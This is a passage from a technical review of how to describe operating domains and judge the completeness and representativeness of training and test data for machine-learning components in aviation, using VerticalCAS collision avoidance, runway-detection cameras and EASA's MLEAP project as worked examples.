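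| Infeasible corner case | Limits that can't occur together, so outside | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | The same outlier with its altitude wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside, but only because the description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

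The category of a record depends on whether it is judged against the operating domain of the model or that of the constituent. A record at Mach 0.1 and 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose domain extends below sea level.

Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories still need formalising. Edge and corner cases are supposed to be disjoint, but an edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit and a corner case has at least one, so every edge case would also be a corner case. The take-off domain also has a sloping side where the infeasible corner is missing, and a point halfway along that side is on the boundary with neither parameter at its limit. Engineers can fix both problems by treating each limit as a constraint, leaving out redundant ones, and counting how many hold with equality at x. The count is zero in the interior, one at an edge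 and two or more at a corner.

A program can then sort most records. It can't pick out inliers or novelty data, because their recorded values look exactly like those of nominal data. Finding an inlier requires a second measurement or the history of the record, and finding novelty data requires someone to realise that a parameter is missing.

### The DLR tables

Werner and colleagues write an operating domain as a table, in a format adapted from the car standard ISO 34503. Each row gives one attribute, its value and unit, and a qualifier, "include" or "exclude". "Include" means the system works under this condition in combination with all the other included values. "Exclude" means nobody may operate the system under this condition. For a learned component, the table has two more columns, for the attribute's distribution and the source of the data. These are some of the 16 rows for VCAS, a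 Python implementation of vertical collision avoidance based on VerticalCAS.

| Group | Subject | Qualifier | Attribute | Value | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Airspace | Include | Type | C | Constant | – |
| Dynamic elements | Intruder | Include | Vertical rate | ±5,000 ft/min | – | Radio broadcast |
| Dynamic elements | Intruder | Include | Relative altitude | ±10,000 ft | – | – |
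| Dynamic elements | Intruder | Include | Time until loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | – | – |
| Dynamic elements | Ownship | Include | Pilot reaction time | 0 s | Constant | – |
| Operating parameters | Ownship | Include | GPS inaccuracy | None | Constant | GPS |

The team derived this table from a longer one for the whole system. They dropped latitude and longitude, which make no difference to a vertical conflict, and replaced the two aircraft's altitudes with the difference between them. The limit of 10,000 feet follows from the maximum vertical rates and the 60 seconds available. The team then diagrammed the entities in an encounter, which led them to add the pilot's reaction time.

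Anyone who can read a spreadsheet can review such a table, but the table cannot express conditions that change over time or constraints that involve several parameters, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules. It can record only the union of all the ranges, so it supplies A₁ to Aₙ in the formal definition but few of the constraints.

The distribution column is also mostly empty. Werner and colleagues fill it in only for constants, because they expect the other distributions to come from the collected data. But the target distribution has to come from a source other than the dataset being judged, because a dataset compared with its own distribution has a distance of zero and is representative by construction.

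Werner and colleagues argue that their tables are better than a rival description of horizontal collision avoidance, which has six parameters where their DLR table has 16. The rival does not specify the type of aircraft, so helicopter data would be acceptable. However, it covers up to 101 seconds before loss of separation, compared with 60 in the DLR table, and distances up to about 185,000 feet, compared with 122,000. The number of parameters is a poor measure of quality because a longer list can describe a smaller domain.

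### Comparing a description with data

Once a description of the operating domain exists, software can compare a dataset with it. The method of Stefani and colleagues produces a list of regions without data, which the team can fill. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* proposes a loop that checks representativeness first and completeness second, on the grounds that adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. This order is doubtful if completeness means having enough records in every part of the domain, because adding records can't leave a part with too few if it already had enough, but adding them to fill a gap does change the proportions. Whichever check comes first, the team has to repeat both on the final dataset.

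Both methods take the description as given. Christensen and colleagues work in the opposite direction and derive a domain from records. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded state, equal to 1 at that state and falling towards 0 with distance, and combine these functions into

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)).

A condition x belongs to the derived domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The threshold is set using records reserved for that purpose, so that about 10% of valid new records would fall outside the domain.

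The researchers tested the method, which uses bell-shaped functions, on 622,110 recorded VCAS states and compared the result with the known domain. More than 99% of the test points it placed inside the domain were actually there, but it missed 41% of the points that belonged inside because the recorded encounters did not cover large parts of the domain. A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the domain, the convex shape wrongly included 55% of test points from that region, compared with 4% for the bell-shaped functions.

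If the comparison shows that part of the written domain has no records, either more data are needed or the description is too wide. Records that fall outside the written domain contain errors, or the description is too narrow. The derived domain should not replace the written one, because any dataset is more or less complete for a domain drawn around it. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the derived domain includes unsafe conditions found in the records and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded.

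### Camera images

These methods need parameters that someone can list, and nobody can list everything that affects a photograph.

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, encountered this problem with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Six parameters define the domain for the aircraft: its distance from the aiming point (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), its angle from the centreline (at most 4 degrees), and its descent angle, yaw, pitch and roll, each within set limits. For the detector, they first described the domain as "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", a description they call unexploitable.

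Christensen and colleagues' notation helps explain what has gone wrong. In it, an image is y = f(x, ω), where x contains the listed parameters and ω, the noise term, is everything else that affects the picture. ω contains very little in VerticalCAS, but in a photograph of a runway it contains the fields, buildings, shadows and tyre marks. A dataset can therefore cover every value of x and still contain hardly any of the variety in ω.

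Cappi and colleagues use the aircraft's position and attitude and the camera's properties to calculate where the runway can appear in the image and how large it can be. They can then check whether the dataset covers these positions and sizes. They found few images in which the runway was very large, as it is when the aircraft is close. These geometric calculations do not help them check the background of the images.

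One reply is to divide the background into categories with an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain and the relations between them. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) built one ontology for emergency vehicles and another for image quality, including blur and fog. They assembled three sets of 504 images, deliberately leaving tow trucks out of one and fog out of another. Database queries that counted the labels exposed both gaps. Such queries can find gaps in the categories that the ontology includes, but those categories came from online knowledge bases and academic papers, so the queries would also miss any scene absent from those sources.

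Wiesbrock, who models railway scenes, proposes to stop adding categories once the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. This is the right aim, since further division would then make no difference to the test. But ten attributes with four values each give more than a million classes, and Wiesbrock admits that it is hardly possible to define such a division systematically. The classes also depend on the system being tested. If snow beside the runway confuses one network but not its successor, the two need different classes, so a description that was fine enough for one may be too coarse for the other.

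Developers can instead use the numbers a neural network computes from each image as the parameters, so that nobody has to list categories. But the network may ignore a detail that matters, in which case two very different scenes produce the same numbers. Christensen and colleagues rejected learned detectors for a similar reason, because the detector would need its own training, assurance and operating domain.

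Learned features are a more convincing way to find gaps. Cappi and colleagues suggest examining which parts of an image a detector relies on. Experts first list what should matter, such as the runway's shape and markings, and what should not, such as the colour of the surrounding land. If the detector relies on the land, the training data need attention. False detections also help. If the detector mistakes a highway for a runway, the team knows to look for traffic signs and central dividers.

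The remaining option is to claim a narrower operating domain. Cappi and colleagues limited the domain to runways with standard threshold markings, with only one runway in the approach cone and nothing hiding it. They later also limited it to clear daylight, because the tool that generated their images could not simulate bad weather. A second tool made the last restriction unnecessary. The aircraft's designers must accept each restriction, since the crew can't rely on the system outside the domain.

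Narrowing the claim is the best starting point because it reduces what the team has to show. The other two approaches mostly help to organise or search what is left. Backgrounds vary enormously even in clear daylight, but there are far fewer of them if the claim covers only 50 named runways. The team can then sample landings on those runways at random across the year instead of trying to list everything a camera might see. The result is a statistical claim about the background that holds only for those runways.

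### When the description is incomplete

A dataset can be complete for a description that is itself incomplete. The VCAS table, for example, has no row for the previous advisory, although in Julian and Kochenderfer's design that input decides which of nine networks runs. Records in which the previous advisory is always "clear of conflict" could cover the whole table and leave eight networks without data. Under the DLR language's rules, an unlisted attribute is assumed to have no effect, and the developers must confirm this separately.

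A listed value can also be wrong. The table sets the pilot's reaction time at zero, following earlier research. Taken literally, this excludes every flight with a human pilot. During a five-second delay, an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 125 feet, more than the 100 feet that separates a near mid-air collision from a miss.

Engineers can spot both of these problems by reading the table, and a range that is too narrow will show up in service when a value falls outside it. A parameter missing from the component's inputs is much harder to find. In the take-off example, the model receives only speed and altitude. In unusually warm air at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, it gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225, even though every recorded value is within range. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may not detect such data in service, because if it could, the missing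 feature would already be in the description.

Comparing datasets can't always distinguish domains that require different responses. Christensen and colleagues treat two domains as similar if they generate the same data, apart from negligible exceptions. A domain that includes air temperature and one that omits it can generate the same pairs of speed and altitude, so they would count as similar even if they require different responses. The definition deliberately leaves out differences of meaning and safety.

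Checking the description against a larger one also can't establish that it is complete, since the larger one might be incomplete too. ISO 34503 uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions that a system may meet, but Cappi and colleagues note that nobody can fully specify it. In the end, someone has to judge that the description is good enough, and the team can support that judgement with evidence.

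Werner and colleagues recommend consulting independent experts, relevant standards and additional datasets. The datasets are the weakest of these sources if they come from the same line of work. The team found no new attributes in the data behind the original VerticalCAS, but those data describe each encounter with only four attributes, all of which the team had already listed. Accident and incident reports are more likely to contain something unexpected, because their authors write down whatever seemed to matter.

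Simulation can test the assumption that an unlisted attribute has no effect. Engineers vary the attribute, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the correct output changes. For the take-off model, a few runs at different temperatures would show the problem, but only if someone thought to vary temperature.

Randomly sampling real operation can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. If observers examine 1,000 independently chosen landings and find nothing that the description leaves out, then at 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of landings contain an omitted condition. That could still be nearly 30 landings in every 10,000, and the bound covers only conditions that the observers would recognise.

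Failures within a single class can also suggest that the description omits something relevant. Suppose a detector fails on 40 of 2,000 images that the description treats as alike, and 38 of those failures are among the 200 images with snow beside the runway. The failure rate is 19% with snow and about 0.1% without, so snow belongs in the description. The team can discover this only if it recorded which images had snow, which is a good reason to record more about each image than the current description requires.

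## Completeness: whether the data cover the operating domain

Engineers have to decide how to divide the operating domain into parts, and how much data each part needs, before they can check whether a dataset covers every part that matters. EASA's concept paper specifies neither. It calls a dataset complete if the data "sufficiently" cover the operating domain, and each project has to define what is sufficient in its data quality requirements.

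### Five definitions of coverage

In this table, O is the operating domain and x₁ to xₙ are the records in the dataset D.

| Definition | D is complete if |
|---|---|
| Cell coverage | every admissible cell b of a grid contains at least m records: n_b ≥ m |
| Combinatorial coverage | every possible combination of t parameter values occurs in at least one record |
| Distance | every point x of O has a record within distance ρ: minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ρ |
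| Convex hull | the smallest convex shape around the records fills O: vol(conv(D) ∩ O) / vol(O) = 1 |
| Estimated density | p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ) is at least c at every point x of O, where K is a bell-shaped function |

Cell coverage is the easiest measure of completeness to use. Engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals, and a cell is a combination of one interval from each parameter. A program counts the records in each cell and lists the cells with too few, so the team knows which data to collect next. But the count does not show where the records lie within a cell, and the result depends on cell size.

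The convex hull tests only the extremes. If the domain is a box with three parameters, eight records at its corners are enough to pass, even if the interior is empty. Adding records inside the hull doesn't change the score.

The distance definition finds holes in the interior, but it needs a common scale for unlike quantities, so someone has to decide how many feet of altitude count as much as one second. The number of records it requires also grows quickly with the number of parameters. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ρ is 0.1, a complete dataset needs at least 5 records for one parameter, 32 for two, 239 for three and about 19,000 for five. Some studies instead measure the volume of the spheres around the records. Stefani and colleagues point out that this measure is very sensitive to the radius and can exceed 100%, for instance when the spheres extend beyond the domain.

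Hirschle and colleagues found density estimates more scalable and useful for locating thinly covered regions. The estimates depend on the width of the bell-shaped function. A wide one smooths over real holes, while a narrow one shows holes between any two records. Using density to define completeness is also a problem because the estimated density always adds up to 1 over the whole space. Adding 1,000 ordinary encounters therefore lowers it everywhere else, and a dataset can fail because it has grown. Multiplying the density by n solves this by giving the expected number of records per unit of volume.

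Many teams check each parameter separately, which is much weaker than any check on combinations. For example, one hundred records along the diagonal of a 100 × 100 grid fill every row and column but only 1% of the cells. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the VerticalCAS records fill about 90% of the altitude intervals, 64% of the intervals for the ownship's vertical rate and all of the time intervals. The study also compares the range of recorded values with the specified range. For time, the result is 375%, because many records lie outside the specified 40 seconds, including some from after the closest approach.

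### The VerticalCAS completeness study

Stefani and colleagues' study from earlier in 2026 uses a strict form of cell coverage that requires at least one record in every admissible cell. Their method starts by merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. Engineers then look for dependencies between the remaining parameters, turn these into constraints, and divide each parameter's range into intervals. VerticalCAS has so few parameters that the team didn't merge any.

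| Input | Intervals | Width of each |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 | 30 ft |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | 32 | 200 ft/min |
| Time to closest approach, τ | 60 | 1 s |
| Previous advisory | 9 | one advisory |

Multiplying the numbers of intervals gives 55,296,000 cells. The team then held two variables fixed. The intruder flew level in the simulated encounters, so its vertical rate needs one interval instead of 32. They also treated the nine previous advisories as one, arguing that this input keeps the advice consistent from second to second and doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. Fixing both leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

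This simplification removes 99.7% of the cells, which narrows the completeness claim. Even full coverage of the remaining 192,000 cells would not show whether the data cover climbing or descending intruders, and it could leave eight of the nine networks without data.

The remaining reductions come from the physics of the encounter. A near mid-air collision requires a vertical gap of less than 100 feet at the closest approach. With a level intruder, only the ownship can close the gap, at 3,200 feet per minute at most, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can close 53.3τ feet, so a collision is possible only if the gap is now no larger than

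h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds, it reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the domain, and no longer excludes anything. If the intruder could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap could close twice as fast and the limit would reach the edge at 13 seconds.

A separate constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, because the ownship is either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing. This halves the grid to 96,000 cells. If the altitude limit is applied at the centre of each cell, it removes another 19,584, which leaves the published total of 76,416.

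| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with at least one record | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Empty cells | 185,545 | 74,415 |

The database contains 1.97 million rows, but they come from simulations that were not designed to fill the grid, and many of the encounters follow similar paths. Coverage fell because the constraints removed 69% of the cells that had records but only 60% of all cells. This is probably because the simulated system told the ownship to climb or descend about 30 seconds before the closest approach, and many encounters were then in the "moving apart" half of the grid, which the constraints exclude. Despite the lower percentage, the team has fewer cells left to simulate, because the number of empty cells fell by 60%. The method lists each of them.

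Stefani and colleagues' constraints are slightly too strict and discard some safety-relevant combinations, although they write that the reduction discards none. For example, if the ownship is 45 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, the constraint removes the encounter because the aircraft are moving apart, but ten seconds later the vertical gap is still only 62 feet. Evaluated at their centres, about 470 of the removed cells lead to a vertical gap of less than 100 feet at the closest approach if neither aircraft changes its vertical rate.

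The altitude limit has a smaller flaw if the team did apply it at cell centres. The cell from 120 to 150 feet and from 0 to 1 second has its centre just above the limit but contains points below it. Keeping every cell that contains a dangerous point would restore more than 1,000 cells. Both errors are easy to correct, and an assessor could find them only because the study states its constraints as formulas.

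Developers still need data from the removed cells to check for false alarms.

### Choosing the size of the cells

A coverage percentage means little without the cell size. Dividing each of the three remaining VerticalCAS ranges in half would give eight cells, which almost any simulation would fill. Halving every interval in the actual grid would give 1,536,000 cells. A team could therefore pass by making the cells larger, so it should fix their size before counting. *Coverage-Driven Verification* forbids changing the number of intervals to achieve a pass in its own check.

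Ideally, a cell is small enough that the same output is correct throughout it. The 30-foot altitude interval is slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, which sounds reasonable. The interval for vertical rate is harder to justify. If two ownships start at the same altitude and their rates differ by 200 feet per minute, they are 10 feet apart after 3 seconds but 200 feet apart after 60. One record may therefore be too few for a cell at 60 seconds, which can contain both an encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision and one that ends with a safe gap.

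Stefani and colleagues recognise that interval width should depend on how strongly a parameter affects safety, and that earlier advisories may need narrower intervals because the pilot still has time to act on them. However, they kept all the widths constant in their demonstration. A better grid would use narrower rate intervals at longer times. At 60 seconds, intervals of 100 feet per minute would limit the spread due to rate to 100 feet.

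The developers of VerticalCAS could go further by looking up the best advisory in their score table at several points in each cell and splitting the cell if the advisories differ. Cells on the border between two advisories would keep splitting, so the process needs a minimum cell size, such as one based on the accuracy of the aircraft's sensors. For most systems, experts would have to estimate where the correct output changes.

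### More parameters, and the pairwise shortcut

Every new parameter multiplies the number of cells by its number of intervals. Restoring the intruder's vertical rate raises the count from 192,000 to 6,144,000, and also restoring the previous advisory raises it to 55,296,000. Adding the pilot's reaction time in ten intervals would raise it to 552,960,000. A system with 20 parameters of ten intervals each has 10²⁰ cells, which no dataset could fill.

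Random sampling makes the task harder still. Even if each of the 76,416 admissible cells were equally likely, it would take about 900,000 records on average to fill them all. Generating encounters for specific empty cells takes far fewer records, but the team can only do this with a simulator or in planned trials.

Combinatorial coverage reduces the burden by requiring only combinations of a few values at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

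CCₜ(D) = (number of t-way combinations in D) / (number of valid t-way combinations).

Pairwise coverage (t = 2) requires every value of each parameter to occur with every value of every other parameter. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that continuous parameters must first be divided into intervals, so the interval size must still be chosen. It also explains that a record with k parameters contains "k choose t" combinations, so relatively few records can cover many combinations. A VerticalCAS record with five inputs, for example, contains ten pairs.

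For the full grid of five inputs, before any constraints, the numbers are as follows.

| t | Combinations to cover | Minimum possible number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 | 100 |
| 2 | 19,280 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 703,216 | 192,000 |
| 4 | 11,074,560 | 6,144,000 |
| 5 | 55,296,000 | 55,296,000 |

Covering every pair of values takes at least 6,000 records, because altitude and time alone form 100 × 60 pairs and each record contains only one of those pairs. A real set may need somewhat more, but it would still be thousands of times smaller than one that fills every cell.

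The case for covering only pairs of values comes from ordinary software. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites evidence that interactions between only a few parameters cause most software failures. It is less clear that this holds for neural networks, since they combine all their inputs from the first layer onwards. A more basic objection applies to collision avoidance, where a collision depends on at least three values together, even when the intruder flies level.

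| Intruder's relative altitude | Ownship's climb rate | Time left | Vertical gap at closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft above | 2,000 ft/min | 30 s | 0 ft |
| 1,000 ft above | 2,000 ft/min | 50 s | 667 ft |
| 1,000 ft above | 0 ft/min | 30 s | 1,000 ft |
| 500 ft below | 2,000 ft/min | 30 s | 1,500 ft |

The encounter in the top row is a collision. The three safe encounters below it together contain every pair of values from that row, so a dataset could achieve full pairwise coverage without including the collision.

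According to *Coverage-Driven Verification*, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the operating domain's parameters in its objective LM-16. Pairwise coverage alone would be too weak for VerticalCAS. A sensible compromise is to cover altitude, vertical rates and time jointly, because they are physically linked, and to use pairwise coverage for parameters such as sensor type or airspace class. Alternatively, engineers can calculate the projected gap at the closest approach and treat it as a separate parameter. Pairwise coverage then includes every combination of projected gap and time, so it can no longer miss collisions.

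A related measure compares two datasets instead of comparing one with the whole domain. It is the share of t-way combinations in the test data that don't occur in the training data:

(number of combinations in the test data but not the training data) / (number of combinations in the test data).

A result of 0 means that the training data contain every combination in the test data, and a result of 1 means that they contain none. This is useful for checking whether the test data contain new combinations, but it can't establish completeness, because the result can still be 0 when neither dataset contains a climbing intruder.

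### What EASA's MLEAP project tried

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project on how to approve machine learning in aviation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the research, and the opinions are theirs, not EASA's. They reviewed more than 80 sources on completeness and representativeness, then tried the most promising methods on small datasets before applying them to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding drone collisions with the ACAS Xu system.

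A method from Asudeh and colleagues improves on a plain list of empty cells by searching for the broadest descriptions that match too few records. In their example, each record describes a person's sex, race and age group. If the dataset has too few Black women in total, the method returns "Black women" once instead of listing each age group. Formally, a "maximum uncovered pattern" matches fewer records than a chosen threshold, while every more general pattern reaches the threshold. In the VerticalCAS data, where the intruder always flies level, this search would return 31 missing intervals of the intruder's vertical rate, whereas a plain list would contain more than 53 million empty cells. The method suits tables with few categories, but the consortium considered it impractical for text and images.

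Methods that use a trained network to examine its own data worked less well. One checks how evenly the examples of each class are spread in the network's internal representation, but it gave inconclusive results on aircraft damage. Cleanlab, a commercial-grade tool for finding faulty data, flagged blurred pictures and near-duplicates but gave no meaningful evidence about completeness. The consortium couldn't get useful statistics from numerical representations of the speech recordings.

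The ACAS Xu experiment shows that arbitrary categories can produce a precise but meaningless result. The researchers split the distance between the aircraft into four classes and counted 94 million records.

| Distance | Assigned risk | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 ft | Extreme | 2.56% |
| 501 to 1,000 ft | High | 2.56% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 ft | Average | 0% |
| Over 2,000 ft | Safe | 94.87% |

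Under the table's limits, hardly any encounters in the dataset count as dangerous, but those limits are wrong. Both aircraft in these data can fly at 1,200 feet per second. If they are 2,001 feet apart and approaching head-on at that speed, the encounter counts as "safe" even though they will collide in less than a second. The researchers recognised the problem but declined to redraw the limits to fit the data, since the limits should come from knowledge of flight. They had chosen them without a thorough expert analysis, to try out the method.

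In the executive summary of the *MLEAP Final Report*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues conclude that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and require rigorous expert analysis, because an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the exact extent of what the data should capture. They recommend that developers combine several methods, some before training and some after, and document which they chose and why, so that experts can judge whether the evidence is sufficient. EASA used early findings from the project in the second version of its concept paper and expects the final report to support its rulemaking on AI.

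Anyone who repeats the VerticalCAS count with the same grid and constraints will get the same answer, so the consortium's term "fuzzy" is too harsh for cell coverage in a small domain. Experts must first use judgement to choose the parameters, intervals and constraints, and a wrong choice affects every number that follows. The term is fair for photographs, where nobody can list the parameters.

### Every cell, or the cells that matter most?

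Stefani and colleagues require a record in every admissible cell, however unlikely the conditions. They contrast this with a testing method by Cotroneo and colleagues, who choose inputs according to how often they occur in operation. The disagreement is about the weights in

C(D) = Σ w_b · 1[n_b ≥ m] / Σ w_b,

where the sums run over all admissible cells and 1[n_b ≥ m] is 1 if cell b has enough records and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, C is the ordinary share of cells covered. Engineers can instead set w_b to the probability of the cell, or to its probability multiplied by the severity of an error there.

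Suppose a domain has 1,000 cells, and 100 of them account for 99.9% of encounters. A dataset that fills only those 100 cells scores 10% with equal weights and 99.9% when weighted by probability. If wrong advice is 1,000 times as likely to cause a collision in the other 900 cells, the dataset scores about 50% when weighted by both probability and severity.

The argument for weighting is mainly practical. A team has a limited budget, and a record from a condition that may never occur takes as much effort to produce as one from a condition that occurs daily. With dozens of parameters, no team can fill every cell. Stefani and colleagues concede that equal weights can lead a team to spend effort on improbable conditions, and they allow it to exclude very unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees.

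Weighting cells by probability alone is a poor fit for a collision-avoidance system, which exists to deal with rare events. The probabilities are also least reliable for those events, because the probability of a cell with no records has to come from a model or an expert's guess. An underestimate would remove the cell from the requirement. Statistical models of how parameters vary together, such as vine copulas, can improve these estimates. But these models don't reduce the number of cells, so they save effort only if the authority accepts gaps in coverage.

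The probabilities of individually excluded cells can also add up to a large total. If each of 10,000 excluded cells has a probability of one in a million, together they account for 1% of encounters. A requirement should therefore limit the combined probability of all excluded cells, with a stricter limit for cells where an error would be severe.

For VerticalCAS, covering every possible cell is better than weighting cells by likelihood. A simulator can produce the missing encounters, so weighting by uncertain probabilities would save little effort. In larger domains, teams have to weight cells, but severity should count at least as much as likelihood. Likelihood is still useful for deciding which gaps to fill first. Filling rare cells also makes the dataset less representative, because its proportions become less realistic.

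### What one record in a cell establishes

If a test set has one record in a cell, the team has exercised the system in that region once, but the system may still not work there. Stefani and colleagues compare this with Voas's model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Putting a record in a cell is equivalent only to running the code.

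Data can pass this completeness test even when the network is often wrong. If the network gives bad advice in 10% of a cell, one random test record in that cell has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Requiring m records instead of one reduces this chance to 0.9ᵐ, which is still 35% for ten records. (How many tests a safety claim needs is a question about the quantity of test data.) A training record in a cell is even weaker evidence that the network is right there, because the training algorithm may fit that record poorly to fit the others better.

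Engineers can draw a stronger conclusion if they know how quickly outputs can change. Let f be a score from the network, g the correct score, and L_f and L_g the fastest rates at which each can change with distance. If a tested point xᵢ lies within ρ of x, then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + (L_f + L_g)ρ.

If the right-hand side is at most e for every advisory, the network also chooses the right advisory at x when the best correct score there exceeds the next best by more than 2e. Near the border between two advisories, the gap is too small for the bound to guarantee the right choice. Provable values of L_f for neural networks also tend to be large, so ρ may have to be tiny and the number of records huge.

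A dense grid of inputs may still cover a network's internal representations sparsely. Stefani and colleagues note that a network can give similar inputs very different internal representations, and quite different inputs similar ones. For some networks, engineers can use formal verification to prove a property for every input in a region, without sampling. Belkacem and colleagues found that most such proofs of robustness and stability apply only locally, and that the tools have difficulty with large networks. Where a proof is feasible, it covers the whole cell, but the dataset still has to supply evidence for the remaining cells.

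## Representativeness: whether the data follow the operating distribution

A dataset can have a record in every cell of the operating domain and still contain far too many encounters of one kind. Representativeness concerns these proportions. If p is the distribution of the data and q is the target distribution, the data are representative when

d(p, q) ≤ ε

for a chosen distance d and tolerance ε. The proportions matter most in test data, because an average over the test set estimates the average in operation only if both contain a similar mix of conditions.

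### Three distances

The total variation distance, already used for the camera images, is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of condition k. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any group of conditions. A distance of 0.05, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, means that no group of conditions is more than 5 percentage points too common or too rare.

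The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios instead of differences:

KL(q‖p) = Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ).

The divergence rises steeply when the data contain too little of something that occurs in the target distribution, and it is infinite if they contain none of it. Swapping p and q gives a different number, so a requirement has to specify the direction.

A transport distance also accounts for how far apart the conditions are. It is the smallest average distance, in feet or seconds, that the records would have to move for their distribution to match the target. For a single parameter, it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions.

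The invented datasets A, B and C record the vertical gap between two aircraft. The transport distance is calculated as if every record lay in the middle of its band.

| Vertical gap | Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 ft | 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 500 to 1,000 ft | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 ft | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1,500 to 2,000 ft | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
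| Total variation | – | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| KL divergence | – | infinite | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| Transport distance | – | 50 ft | 50 ft | 150 ft |

Total variation gives all three datasets the same score, although A has no encounters in the most dangerous band. Only the KL divergence separates A from B. The transport distance shows that the misplaced records in C are further from where they belong.

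Software handles infinity poorly, so engineers usually replace an empty share with a small number. The KL divergence of A is 1.07 if that number is one in a million and 0.38 if it is one in a thousand, so the result depends heavily on a number unrelated to aircraft. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this by also using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and is always finite. For A it is 0.040.

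Total variation is the best default for a requirement. A reviewer can understand "at most 5 points" without training in information theory, and a separate completeness requirement can deal with empty bands. Total variation also satisfies the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not. If the source of the data is within 7 points of the target and the target is within 4 points of real operation, the source is therefore within 11 points of real operation.

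### Which distribution is the right one?

EASA's phrase "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" makes sense if "uniformly" means that every real encounter has the same chance of selection, as when statisticians sample uniformly from a population. Such sampling reproduces the proportions found in operation. The phrase makes little sense if "uniformly" means an equal share for every condition, but EASA's full sentence refers to the "input space", which suggests conditions rather than encounters.

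Giving every condition an equal share of the data is ambiguous when the parameter is continuous. Suppose intruders can appear anywhere in a circle with a radius of 56,000 feet. Spreading them evenly over the circle's area puts 25% of them within 28,000 feet of the center, while spreading their distances evenly from 0 to 56,000 feet puts 50% there. Both datasets are "uniform", but the total variation distance between them is 0.25.

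EASA may have used "right" as an earlier project did. In a passage on checking inputs in service, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the right distribution as the one that developers identify from the requirements. On this reading, the applicant's task under the concept paper is to match a written target, so a dataset can be representative in EASA's sense even if the target is wrong. A clearer wording would be: "The data are independent draws from a source whose distribution is within ε of the documented target distribution." The applicant would then have to justify the target separately.

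A third version of the concept paper may resolve the ambiguity. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August and still called it "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a DLR study from August 2026, proposes an order of preference for finding a target distribution. Engineers use representative real-world data if they have any, then data from a reference simulation, then a distribution with a physical justification, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined. They record the source and the reasoning at every step. The order is sensible, but its first step assumes someone has already established that the real-world data are representative.

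Real-world data give only an estimate of the operating distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the distance instead of a single value. They first discard any real conditions outside the operating domain. They then combine observations with a prior, an initial belief about the shares, which counts as n₀ imaginary observations. If the prior gives a condition the share y, and k of n real observations fall under it, its estimated share is

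(n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n).

Since nobody can justify one exact prior, they let n₀ vary between two limits and calculate the distance at each limit.

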